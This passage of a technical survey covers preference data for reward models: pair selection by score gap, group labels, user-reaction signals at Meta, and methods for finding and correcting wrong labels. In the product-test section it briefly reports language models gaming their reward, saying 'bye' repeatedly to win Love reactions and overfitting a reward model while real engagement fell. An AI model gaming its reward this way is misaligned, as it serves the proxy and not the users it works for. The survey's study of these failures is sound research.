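Other researchers select pairs by a model's estimate of the score gap, and their results appear to conflict. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend pairs with large gaps. They trained a reward model on the human labels in HH, used it to estimate the gap in every training pair, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained language models with PPO and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with those people had preferred.

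Keeping only the 40% to 60% of pairs that differed most worked best, with the exact share depending on the language model. This raised the win rate by 5 to 11 percentage points over training on all pairs. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of several cut-offs using the same test results. Performance generally began to fall when they kept less than about half the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. Keeping the pairs that differed least produced reward models that were less than 50% accurate.

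Lin and colleagues also checked the labels by asking GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs 12 times each. On wide pairs, its judgements were more consistent and matched the human labels more often, which supports the idea that the filter removes doubtful labels. The filtered reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the unfiltered ones, but they had higher "calibrated accuracy", the average probability a model assigns to the labelled preference. Since actual accuracy didn't rise with it, the increase could simply be overconfidence.

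Their mathematical argument for wide pairs is less convincing. It compares the loss from a single label with the loss from the true vote share, p. If the model's gap is correct and the label marks the better response, the two losses differ by (1 − p) × gap. This difference is small for very wide pairs, but it is zero when the gap is zero, so the argument gives no reason to prefer wide pairs to the closest ones.

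*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Training on the pairs with the narrowest gap between responses worked better than training on random pairs, and training on the widest worked worst. Adding the 5,000 widest pairs to the 15,000 narrowest lowered the win rate. For each prompt, a language model wrote eight responses, which makes 28 possible pairs, and the researchers chose one pair for a reward model called PairRM to label. They estimated the gap from the language model's own preference, which DPO defines by how much training has changed the probability of each response.

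Part of the explanation may be that people make more mistakes on close pairs, while PairRM's labels are correct by definition when PairRM also judges the results. There must be another cause too, because narrow pairs also gave better results when GPT-4 was the judge.

The two teams also measured different gaps. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the language model ranked the narrowest pairs correctly about 55% of the time and the widest only 61% to 63%, so its preferences were a poor guide to the true gaps. A narrow estimated gap mainly meant the language model had not learned to tell the two responses apart, even if one was clearly better.

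Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two measures:

value of a pair = gap according to a separate reward model − gap according to the language model

The measure uses the absolute values of both gaps, and a pair scores highly if the reward model's gap is wide and the language model's gap is still narrow. On AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model. Selecting for either a wide reward-model gap or a narrow language-model gap alone also helped, but less than selecting for both.

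Ignoring the direction of the gaps protects against some wrong labels. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model favoured the right answer by 5.5. If direction counted, the pair's value would be 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average, and the pair would look especially useful. When both gaps are treated as positive, its value is only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

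Simulated annotators who make mistakes provide another test of the label explanation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) used a reward model as the annotator and added errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. It compared training on pairs made from the best and worst of ten responses with training on pairs made from the two middle-ranked ones. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model.

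| Work | Source of the labels | Estimate of the gap | Pairs that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding and Mansoor | People | Agreement between annotators | A spread |
| Lin and colleagues | People | Reward model trained on the same labels | Widest 40–60% |
| Sun and colleagues | Reward model with added errors | The same reward model | Wide |
| Yang and colleagues | Reward model without added errors | Language model in training | Narrow |
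| Huang and colleagues | Reward model without added errors | Separate reward model and language model in training | Wide for the first, narrow for the second |

The pattern makes more sense if a useful pair needs a trustworthy label and has to correct something the model in training gets wrong. Whether the labels came from people or models doesn't explain it, because wide pairs also helped with labels from reward models. A separate reward model's estimate is better evidence of whether the label is right, while the trained model's own estimate is better evidence of what it still has to learn. No experiment in the table varies label errors and the source of the estimate independently, so their relative importance is uncertain.

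How far apart the two responses should be also depends on the amount of data. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues spaced the true scores evenly while keeping their order. This widened the smallest gaps and made the learned rankings more accurate, but mostly when data was scarce. With more data, the model could rank even close responses correctly. A developer with only a few thousand pairs therefore has more reason to avoid the closest ones.

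*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for clear preferences. It bounds the regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest. Without an assumption about how often responses are nearly tied, cutting the reward model's squared error to an eighth only halves the bound. If the best response nearly always wins clearly, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the squared error.

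This doesn't show that developers should discard close pairs. The bound improves because the reward model has easier choices to make, and removing close pairs from the training data doesn't make later choices easier. In their simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities for some pairs with values between 40% and 60%, and regret rose as they replaced more. The replacement changed the labels even on pairs with a wide true gap, so the simulation tested the harm from ambiguous labels, not the value of close pairs.

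### Comparing responses to different prompts

Responses to the same prompt from one language model are often similar in quality. Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts to widen the difference in quality. A reward model scores each response separately, so the Bradley–Terry loss works the same way for these pairs.

Comparing responses to different prompts widens the score gaps because prompts differ in how good their typical response is. Suppose the scores of responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the average scores of different prompts also have a standard deviation of 1. The average gap is then 1.13 between responses to the same prompt and 1.60 between responses to different prompts. An annotator whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model labels 73% of same-prompt pairs correctly and 78% of cross-prompt pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that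 cross-prompt comparisons generally improve label accuracy when scores for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

Each label in this example provides about 50% more information, according to the rule for the effective number of labels. But some of that information is about which prompts tend to get good responses, which doesn't help a reward model choose between responses to the same prompt.

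Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH, and different amounts of data and label noise. They trained small reward models on numerical representations of the prompts and responses, then used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. They scored the picks with the same reward model that had supplied the training labels. In the main comparison, with 40,000 labels, pairing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than pairing responses to the same prompt.

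Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the same-prompt responses they replaced were similar. They helped greatly compared with pairs of two middle-ranked responses, but only a little compared with pairs of the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt had gaps about as small as the middle-ranked ones, so cross-prompt pairs could help with ordinary data.

Widening the score gap between two responses helps only up to a point. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses with fairly close scores, because when the gap is wide, a small error in the predicted preference probability causes a large error in the estimated gap. An error of one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 0.04 when the scores are equal and by about 0.6 when they differ by 4.

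The experiments also avoided the hardest practical problem, because no person had to make a cross-prompt comparison. An annotator might have to decide whether a perfect answer to a simple geography question is better than a mostly correct explanation of a tax rule, and it isn't obvious whether to reward correctness, usefulness or the difficulty of the task. A developer could ask annotators which response better serves the user who wrote its prompt, but they may interpret that question differently, and they would have to read two prompts for every label.

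Reward model training uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so labels on same-prompt pairs provide no direct evidence about how scores for different prompts should compare. Comparing scores across prompts may therefore not be meaningful.

Before adopting the method, a developer could have several people judge a few hundred cross-prompt pairs and a few hundred same-prompt pairs. If the judges agree no more often on the cross-prompt pairs, there is little reason to expect the wider gaps to make labels more accurate.

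## Learning from one label for a group of examples

A group label covers many examples at once, unlike the labels discussed so far, which each belong to a single pair or item. Group labels can come from a person who compares two sets of outputs and picks the better set, or from a product test in which different users try two versions of a chatbot. They can also result from privacy rules. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Apple's SKAdNetwork, through which an advertiser can learn that 10% of the people who saw an ad installed the app, but not who they were.

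Researchers call this problem learning from label proportions, or learning from aggregate responses. Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, trace it to a 2005 paper by de Freitas and Kück on learning about individuals from group statistics.

### Training on a group total

The usual method has the model make a prediction for every example in the group, averages the predictions, and compares the average with the label:

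loss = (group label − average prediction)²

Suppose a group contains ten comparisons between a new chatbot's reply and an old chatbot's reply. The new chatbot won seven, so the group label is 0.7. For each comparison, the reward model predicts a 60% chance that the new chatbot wins. With squared loss, the correction to a prediction is proportional to the label minus the prediction.

| Labels available | Correction to each of the seven wins | Correction to each of the three losses | Total |
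|---|---|---|---|
| One for each comparison | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| One for the group | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

The total correction is the same, but the group label spreads it evenly, so the predictions for the three losses move in the wrong direction. The reward model can learn which replies deserve credit only by comparing groups. If polite replies are common in groups that won eight times out of ten and rare in groups that won five, training will raise the scores of polite replies.

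A simpler method copies the group label onto every member, so all ten comparisons get a target of 0.7. Javanmard and colleagues show that, with squared loss, the loss on these copied labels equals the group loss plus a penalty on differences between the predictions within a group. If the model predicts 0.9 for five comparisons and 0.5 for the other five, the average is 0.7 and the group loss is zero. The loss on the copied labels is 0.04, even if the model is right that the first five are more likely to be wins.

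Copying the group's average label to each member is easier than using a group loss, which needs all members of a group in the same training batch, as *PriorBoost* (2024) points out. But in random groups of ten, each member contributes only a tenth of its group's average, so copying shrinks the fitted weights to about a tenth of their true size. The responses may still be ranked correctly, but the gaps between their scores will be much too small.

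### What grouping costs

The information lost by labeling groups instead of individual examples is easiest to calculate for a linear model with one feature. Suppose the feature *x*, measured from its average, has variance *v*, and each example's label is *wx* plus a random error with variance *s*². A single label provides, on average, *v*/*s*² of information about the weight *w*, and *n* labels provide *nv*/*s*².

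Now suppose the developer sees only the average label of each group of *k* examples. Averaging divides the variance of the error by *k*. If the groups are random, it also divides the variance of the feature by *k*, because high and low values cancel out. The information from one group label is therefore

(v/k) / (s²/k) = v/s²

which is the same as from one individual label. There are only n/k groups, so the information falls from *n* labels' worth to n/k.

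If the members of each group are identical, averaging still reduces the error but leaves the feature unchanged. Each group label is then worth *k* individual labels, and nothing is lost. For groups in between, let *r* be the correlation between the feature values of two members of the same group. The *n* examples are then worth

n × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

individual labels. For 10,000 examples in groups of ten, that gives:

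| Similarity within groups (*r*) | Equivalent number of individual labels |
|---|---|
| 0 (random groups) | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 |
| 1 (identical members) | 10,000 |

Javanmard and colleagues prove the corresponding result for many features and random groups. The group loss then amounts to ordinary least squares on n/k samples, so it needs more groups than features. With 100 examples per feature and groups of ten, their formula gives an expected squared error 11 times as large as with individual labels. In this case, copying the labels does better than the group loss only if the variance of the random error is more than about seven times that of the true scores.

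### How to form the groups

These results suggest making groups small, putting similar examples together, and making the groups as different from one another as possible. A developer might group chatbot replies by type of request and style of response. Comparing a group of ten short refusals with a group of ten long ones would show how users feel about the length of refusals, whereas comparing two random mixtures would show very little. Privacy limits how small and uniform the groups can be, because a total for ten nearly identical people makes it easier to guess each person's answer.

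It is hard to form groups of similar examples when examples differ in many ways. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50,000 examples with 32 unrelated features and trained a linear model with the group loss. Grouping similar examples instead of random ones reduced the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0082 with groups of ten, and from 0.0423 to 0.0392 with groups of fifty. Group size mattered more. With random groups, the error rose about fourfold when groups were five times as large, close to what the n/k rule predicts.

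Sorting examples by label before grouping them was worse than grouping at random, and its error was 0.0458 for groups of ten. The researchers' error bound suggests this is because sorting by label spreads the group averages out mainly in one direction, but they need to vary in every direction for the model to learn every weight.

Neither team tested these losses on reward models. Javanmard and colleagues ran simulations and trained a small neural network to predict Boston house prices. The group loss worked best with groups of 80 homes, and copied labels worked best with groups of 240. However, the dataset has only about 500 homes, so groups of 240 left only two labels to learn from. Their theory also assumes numerical labels and a linear model. The n/k rule is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a reward model with fixed features, but it is less certain when training changes the whole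 network.

### Asking people to compare groups

A person who compares groups of examples can choose which examples go in each group. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges video clips of a simulated robot by similarity. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't fit, and marks the better group.

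The system trains on pairs of clips rather than on group averages. Each pair has one clip from each group and gets the label given to the groups. Groups of eight and five clips produce eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Training on all 40 possible pairs instead often produced policies that got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Copying the verdict to each pair of examples works only if scores within each group are similar. Suppose the average scores of two groups differ by 1. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, about 24% of the pairs will have the wrong label even when the person picks the right group. If the standard deviation is 0.25, only 0.2% will.

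Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users on six control tasks, with five training runs per task and method. One simulated user compared single clips and another compared groups that an algorithm had picked. A third explored the clips and chose groups that covered the range from bad to good behaviour. The table shows the average final reward, where higher is better.

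| Task | Single clips | Groups picked by an algorithm | Groups picked by the simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |
| MountainCar | 18,059 | 18,363 | 18,259 |
| GridWorld | 762 | 712 | 770 |

After putting the tasks on a common scale, the researchers found a significant advantage for user-picked groups over single clips. They report it as 69%, but it appears to be a difference of 0.69 on that scale, because their three percentages add up exactly (41.30 + 28.04 = 69.34), as differences on a scale would. The differences between algorithm-picked groups and single clips, and between user-picked and algorithm-picked groups, were not significant.

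Group comparisons also produced more labels, an average of 690 with user-picked groups and 1,209 with algorithm-picked groups, compared with 400 with single clips. When every method had the same number of labels, algorithm-picked groups did significantly worse than single clips. User-picked groups still had the highest average, but their lead over single clips was no longer significant. The simulated user also had an unrealistic advantage because it chose its groups using the true rewards.

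Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then tried both interfaces on the Hopper task, for 21 minutes each. They produced 87% more labels with the group interface, and 10.8% of those labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single clips. Kompatscher and colleagues conclude that people make fewer mistakes when both groups are uniform, because misjudging one clip matters less when the others in its group look similar. Measured by the effective number of labels, the group interface provided about twice as much information in the same time, but this overstates the gain because several labels come from one decision. Robots trained with the group labels earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

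Participants found the group interface more demanding, and the researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time. They doubt the design would scale to language models. Reading two groups of chatbot replies would also take much longer than glancing at two groups of falling robots.

### User reactions and product tests

Companies that run chatbots collect reactions to single responses and totals for whole product tests. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a response from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction. Users give this reaction to about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of responses that had it to 10% in their million training examples.

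They then trained a language model on this reward together with helpfulness and safety rewards, which came from annotators' preferences and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They compared three versions in a product test, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
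| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the largest weight, the language model sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a Love reaction, because users often react at the end of a conversation they enjoyed. The reaction is attached to the last message, but earlier messages may have prompted it. A label on a single response can therefore have the same credit problem as a group label.

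*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports similar problems with thumbs-up clicks on Meta's AI chatbot characters. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed, so a model trained on the clicks preferred long answers over clarifying questions. The share of positive reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict clicks from the type of use without judging the response.

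Nie and colleagues therefore kept user reactions out of reinforcement learning. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. Predictions of whether the user would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation were used only to help select responses for the language model to imitate.

| Signal | What it describes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator preference | Two responses | Main reward in both projects |
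| Love reaction | One response | Additional reward (Han and colleagues) |
| Thumbs-up, or continuing the conversation | One response | Selecting training examples (Nie and colleagues) |
| Still using the chatbot in the second week | One user's experience | Choosing which reaction to predict (Han and colleagues) |
| Reaction rate or engagement in a product test | All responses from one version | Comparing versions (both) |

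Product tests supply too few labels to train a reward model. After the public launch, Nie and colleagues tested eight new versions in about nine months, which gave them only eight comparisons. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike on average, so each test compares the versions fairly, but it doesn't identify which responses made the difference. Han and colleagues got more detail by breaking down their results by type of conversation. They found the largest increases in Love reactions in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

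Product tests are more useful for checking a reward model. Han and colleagues averaged their Love model's predictions over 10,000 prompts for each of ten chatbot versions, none of them trained directly on Love reactions. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in real reaction rates. The calculation resembles the group loss, but it uses the group label to test the model instead of training it. The "bye" responses show why a high correlation doesn't make the model safe to optimise against.

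A product test also exposed a failure in the twelfth version of Meta's characters. On conversations from real users, a reward model preferred that version's responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in the product test, the number of active users barely changed and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the language model had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards they aimed to keep this win rate below 65%. Separate counts of style features showed a sharp rise in emojis, which the team reduced by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data.

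## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Once the data exists, a developer can search it for wrong labels without asking anyone to vote again. Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Train one or more reward models on the noisy labels.
2. Use them to score both responses in every pair.
3. Flag the pairs whose rejected response gets the higher score.
4. Drop the flagged pairs, flip their labels, give them less weight, or send them back to people.

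The search works because random errors follow no pattern. A network usually learns patterns that many pairs share before it memorises exceptions, so for a while it predicts the right answer even where the label is wrong. With more training it can fit the wrong labels too, and then the search misses them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 of them. For the vast majority of pairs, models that had trained on the pair predicted its label better than models that hadn't. A developer can limit the problem by scoring each pair with models that haven't seen its label, or by scoring early in training.

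### What a filter gains and loses

A detector misses some wrong labels and flags some right ones. Suppose that 20% of the labels on 10,000 pairs are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It flags 1,600 wrong labels and 800 right ones. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves 7,600, of which 400, or about 5%, have the wrong label. The effective number of labels, n(1 − 2e)², where n is the number of pairs and e is the fraction with wrong labels, rises from 3,600 to about 6,080, although the dataset has shrunk by about a quarter.

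Flipping the flagged labels keeps all 10,000 pairs but makes 800 correct labels wrong. Together with the 400 errors the detector missed, this leaves 12% of the labels wrong, and the effective number of pairs is about 5,780.

A weaker detector, which flags 40% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, also flags 2,400 pairs. The table compares the two detectors.

| What happens to the 2,400 flagged pairs | Effective number, strong detector | Effective number, weak detector |
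|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Drop them | 6,080 | 3,560 |
| Flip their labels | 5,780 | 1,940 |
| Give them the best weight | 6,350 | 3,820 |
| Replace each label with a new vote | 6,790 | 4,410 |

With the weak detector, dropping the flagged pairs gains nothing, and flipping their labels nearly halves the effective number, because two thirds of the flagged labels were right. For a small group of flagged pairs in a dataset with 20% errors, dropping helps only if more than 35% of the flagged labels are wrong, and flipping is better than dropping only if more than 65% are. The second threshold rises as the rest of the data gets cleaner. For the strong detector it is 71%, and 67% of the flagged labels are wrong, so dropping is slightly better than flipping.

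The best weight for a group of labels is proportional to 1 − 2e, where e is the group's error rate. For the strong detector, this means flipping the flagged labels and counting each a little over a third as much as an unflagged one. For the weak detector, it means leaving the flagged labels as they are and counting each about half as much as an unflagged one. Reweighting never does worse than dropping the flagged labels, but the developer has to know how often they are wrong.

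The last row assumes that the new votes are also wrong 20% of the time, which is optimistic if the flagged pairs are harder than average. It also requires 2,400 more votes. Using those votes to label new pairs, without any filtering, would raise the effective number to about 4,460, so rechecking is the better use of them only with the strong detector. Chen and colleagues similarly found that rechecking helped for suspicious examples but not for random ones. If new pairs are cheap, though, labelling 2,400 of them and running the strong detector on all 12,400 is better still, with an effective number of about 7,540.

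### Preference strength

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2024) applied this procedure to the HH dataset, training ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. It defined a pair's preference strength as the score of the response labeled as preferred minus the score of the rejected one, averaged over the ten models. For about 25% of the training pairs, the strength was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though all ten had been trained on those labels.

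In one such pair, a user asked how to study efficiently, and the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's strength was −5.9. In a pair where a user wanted help with a running routine, both replies asked what kind, and the strength was 0.003. In a pair where the preferred reply refused to give a singer's home address and the other supplied one, the strength was 9.2.

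The researchers checked the measure by having GPT-4 label the validation set, which they sorted by strength into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the human labels in the lowest group, 54% in the group with strength nearest zero and 96% in the highest. If GPT-4 was right, a developer should flip the labels in the lowest group and drop or down-weight the pairs near zero.

Next, Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the two weakest tenths were less accurate than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining tenths produced more accurate models, but the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. That model's training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which suggests it had learned superficial patterns.

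Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made the models trained on them more accurate. This was almost bound to happen, because reversing every label in a training set roughly reverses the trained model's scores, so a model that was right 40% of the time would become right about 60% of the time. The below-chance accuracy before flipping is also weak evidence that the labels were wrong. The labels in the lowest tenths contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset, so a model trained only on those pairs learns something like the opposite, even if the labels record the sincere preferences of a minority. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence because they come from outside the dataset.

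Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the full dataset after flipping or softening the suspicious labels. These models scored lower on the original validation labels than the ordinary model did, but their accuracy was steadier on GPT-4's labels. They conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise. It might also have learned human preferences that GPT-4's labels don't reflect. Language models trained with the denoised reward models responded clearly better to harmful prompts and slightly better to ordinary ones, but GPT-4 also judged these responses.

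In a later version of the method, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaces each label with the soft label σ(preference strength), with no cut-off between right and wrong labels. A strength of −5.9 gives a target of 0.003, which effectively flips the label, and a strength near zero gives a target of about one half. The new reward model therefore learns to copy the average of the first ten reward models. The original label has no further influence, and any bias that the ten models share passes to the new one.

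### Two models that select data for each other

A model that filters its own training data can entrench its mistakes. If it wrongly rejects one kind of label, it stops training on that kind and can't correct the error. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to avoid this by training two reward models together, a method they call collaborative reward modelling. From each batch of data, each model selects the pairs whose labels it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on that selection. The share of pairs to keep is one minus the expected error rate, so a developer who expects 20% errors keeps 80%. Both models also train on pairs with wide score gaps before pairs with narrow ones, which keeps them at a similar level.

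The collaborative method was tested on 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels flipped at random. The table gives accuracy with ordinary training and then with the collaborative method. Skywork-Reward is a carefully filtered preference dataset from 2024.

| Training data and test | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, tested on HH | 68.1% → 72.4% | 66.5% → 70.4% | 60.0% → 61.1% |
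| HH, tested on RewardBench | 66.5% → 77.6% | 65.8% → 76.2% | 64.4% → 74.4% |
| UltraFeedback, tested on UltraFeedback | 72.6% → 73.6% | 67.3% → 71.7% | 62.6% → 64.1% |
| UltraFeedback, tested on RewardBench | 71.8% → 74.6% | 70.2% → 74.0% | 66.5% → 72.1% |
| Skywork-Reward, tested on RewardBench | 83.9% → 86.2% | 69.4% → 78.8% | 60.6% → 69.4% |

The collaborative method did better in every case. The paper's headline result is a gain of 9.9 points on RewardBench after training on HH with 40% of labels flipped. But the gain was larger, at 11.1 points, with no labels flipped, so most of it can't come from catching flipped labels. It may come from catching errors already in HH, or from showing the models easy pairs first.

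On HH's own test set, the gain at 40% noise was only 1.1 points. The labels contained little information at that noise level. If 25% of HH's labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 40% at random would make 45% of them wrong.

When each model selected its own data instead, accuracy was lower, which supports exchanging selections. The exchange helps with mistakes that only one of the models makes. It does little to correct a bias in the labels, because both models learn from the same labels. The method also roughly doubles the compute needed for training and requires an estimate of the error rate, although keeping between 70% and 90% of the pairs gave competitive results.

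The improvement carried over to language models trained with PPO on HH. With the collaborative reward model, GPT-4 preferred the language model's helpful replies to reference replies 44% of the time and the reference replies 14% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the figures were 32% and 25%.

### Starting from labels that people have checked

In the largest cleaning project of this kind, *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million public preference pairs and cleaned them in two stages, using both models and careful human work.

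In the first stage, people verified a small set of labels. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each human-verified pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs to label next. They retrieved fewer for pairs that it got right with confidence. They repeated this process eight times.

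The second stage was automated. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-verified labels. One rule kept a pair if its label matched the output of that model and of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. After all the checks, 26 million of the 40 million pairs remained.

The 12 million uncurated pairs had added almost nothing. In contrast, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the project beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks. Those curated pairs made up only 1.8% of a 16-million-pair collection.

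The project used little human labelling for its size. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the labels cost between $8,000 and $84,000. This excludes the cost of running the language models and the unpaid work of researchers who helped with the labelling.

Checking the labels improved the reward model more when annotators had more information. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models to check facts and run code. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that the original labellers may not have had.

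The researchers also repeated the first stage without any human guidance. The table shows average scores after the eighth round.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pairs | 72.2 |
| Filtered without people | 74.2 |
| Filtered without people, rejected labels flipped and added back | 74.5 |
| Filtered with people | 79.0 |
| Filtered with people, rejected labels flipped and added back | 83.0 |

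Flipping added four points with human guidance but almost nothing without it, perhaps because the flips made without guidance were less accurate. In a separate check of the automatic stage, people agreed with 92% of the flips when the filter included the model trained on human-verified labels, but with only 57% to 61% when it used ordinary reward models. In the 20%-error example, flips must be right 65% of the time to beat dropping the pairs, so 60% is not enough.

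New information came from the labelling models as well as from people. The labelling models included some of the strongest language models then available, several with web search. Combined into a single judge, the language models averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks, not far below the 88.6 of the project's best reward model. That reward model must have learned some of what it knew from them.

### Weights learned from a small trusted set

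*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a method that weights training pairs by their effect on the finished model. The method needs a small set of trusted pairs, called the target set. All training pairs start with a weight of 1. The method trains a reward model and calculates, for each training pair, how the loss on the target set would change if that pair had counted slightly more. This quantity is called a metagradient because it is the slope of the final result with respect to a choice made before training. The method then lowers the weights of pairs that increase the target loss, raises the weights of pairs that reduce it, and trains again.

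Weights can fall to zero but not below, so the method never flips a label. A low weight also doesn't always mean the label is wrong. If the target set is about science, a correctly labelled pair of poems may get a low weight because it doesn't help with science.

The researchers, several of whom work at Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, trained 500-million-parameter reward models on up to 155,577 comparisons from its users. When the target set was 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and programming, the learned weights lowered the loss on separate test pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about these subjects. Weighting raised the typical probability the model gave the preferred response from 52% to 57%, which is still far from confident.

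In another test, the researchers mixed in pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. The method lowered the weights of those pairs and, in almost all mixtures, recovered the performance lost by adding them. Adding 110,000 comparisons labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human-labelled ones also improved on the human labels alone when the method learned the weights, but not when all pairs counted equally.

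Keeping or dropping whole pairs worked less well than using learned weights. In the same experiment, the best selection method reached a loss of 0.619 on the science test, compared with 0.578 for learned weights. When the selection methods kept only a small share of the data, the preferred responses they kept tended to be longer, which may have taught the reward model to favour length.

The trusted pairs could instead go straight into the training data. Driss and colleagues compared these uses and found that reserving 250 trusted pairs for setting the weights and training on the rest worked best at every budget. The method's main drawback is computing time, since it needs several complete training runs. Developers can reduce this time by learning the weights on a small model, since weights from the 500-million-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. A formula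 that predicts a pair's weight from its text also worked on new pairs.

### When the model is wrong and the label is right

Filtering out labels that contradict a model's predictions relies on the assumption that the model is right more often than those labels. Critics object that this removes whatever the model predicts poorly, including correct labels on close pairs and labels that reflect the views of minorities.

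Close pairs are a problem even when the filter works as intended, because votes for the lower-scoring response keep the fitted gap small. Suppose a filter removes 80% of those votes and 10% of the others. The odds in favour of the better response are multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which adds about 1.5 to the fitted gap. If 55% of people prefer the better response, the filtered labels show about 85% preferring it. The ranking stays the same, but the reward model becomes overconfident. Real filters probably distort near ties less than this, because the models' scores are also close on those pairs and give weaker grounds for removing a label.

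Verhoeven and colleagues found several reasons to distrust a model's disagreement with a label, though they didn't test a filter based on it. Training on a pair helped most when the user had rated the two responses far apart, so the labels that a trained model still disagrees with will tend to include close calls. In PRISM, where the replies came from 21 chatbots, the reward models learned to score the style of certain chatbots higher. They did much worse on unseen pairs in which a reply from one of those chatbots had lost. A filter would probably flag such labels even when the less popular chatbot had given the better answer.

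In a second dataset, the reward models were much less accurate on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. Nearly all of the group had joined in a separate round of recruitment. A filter that relied on these models would remove more of this group's labels, even though there is no evidence that these people labeled less carefully.

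*Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges some of this. Its annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better, and their detailed instructions may not capture minority preferences. The paper also says that not every discarded pair was incorrect or useless. About three quarters of its pairs concern fairly objective questions, so its success is weaker evidence about matters of taste.

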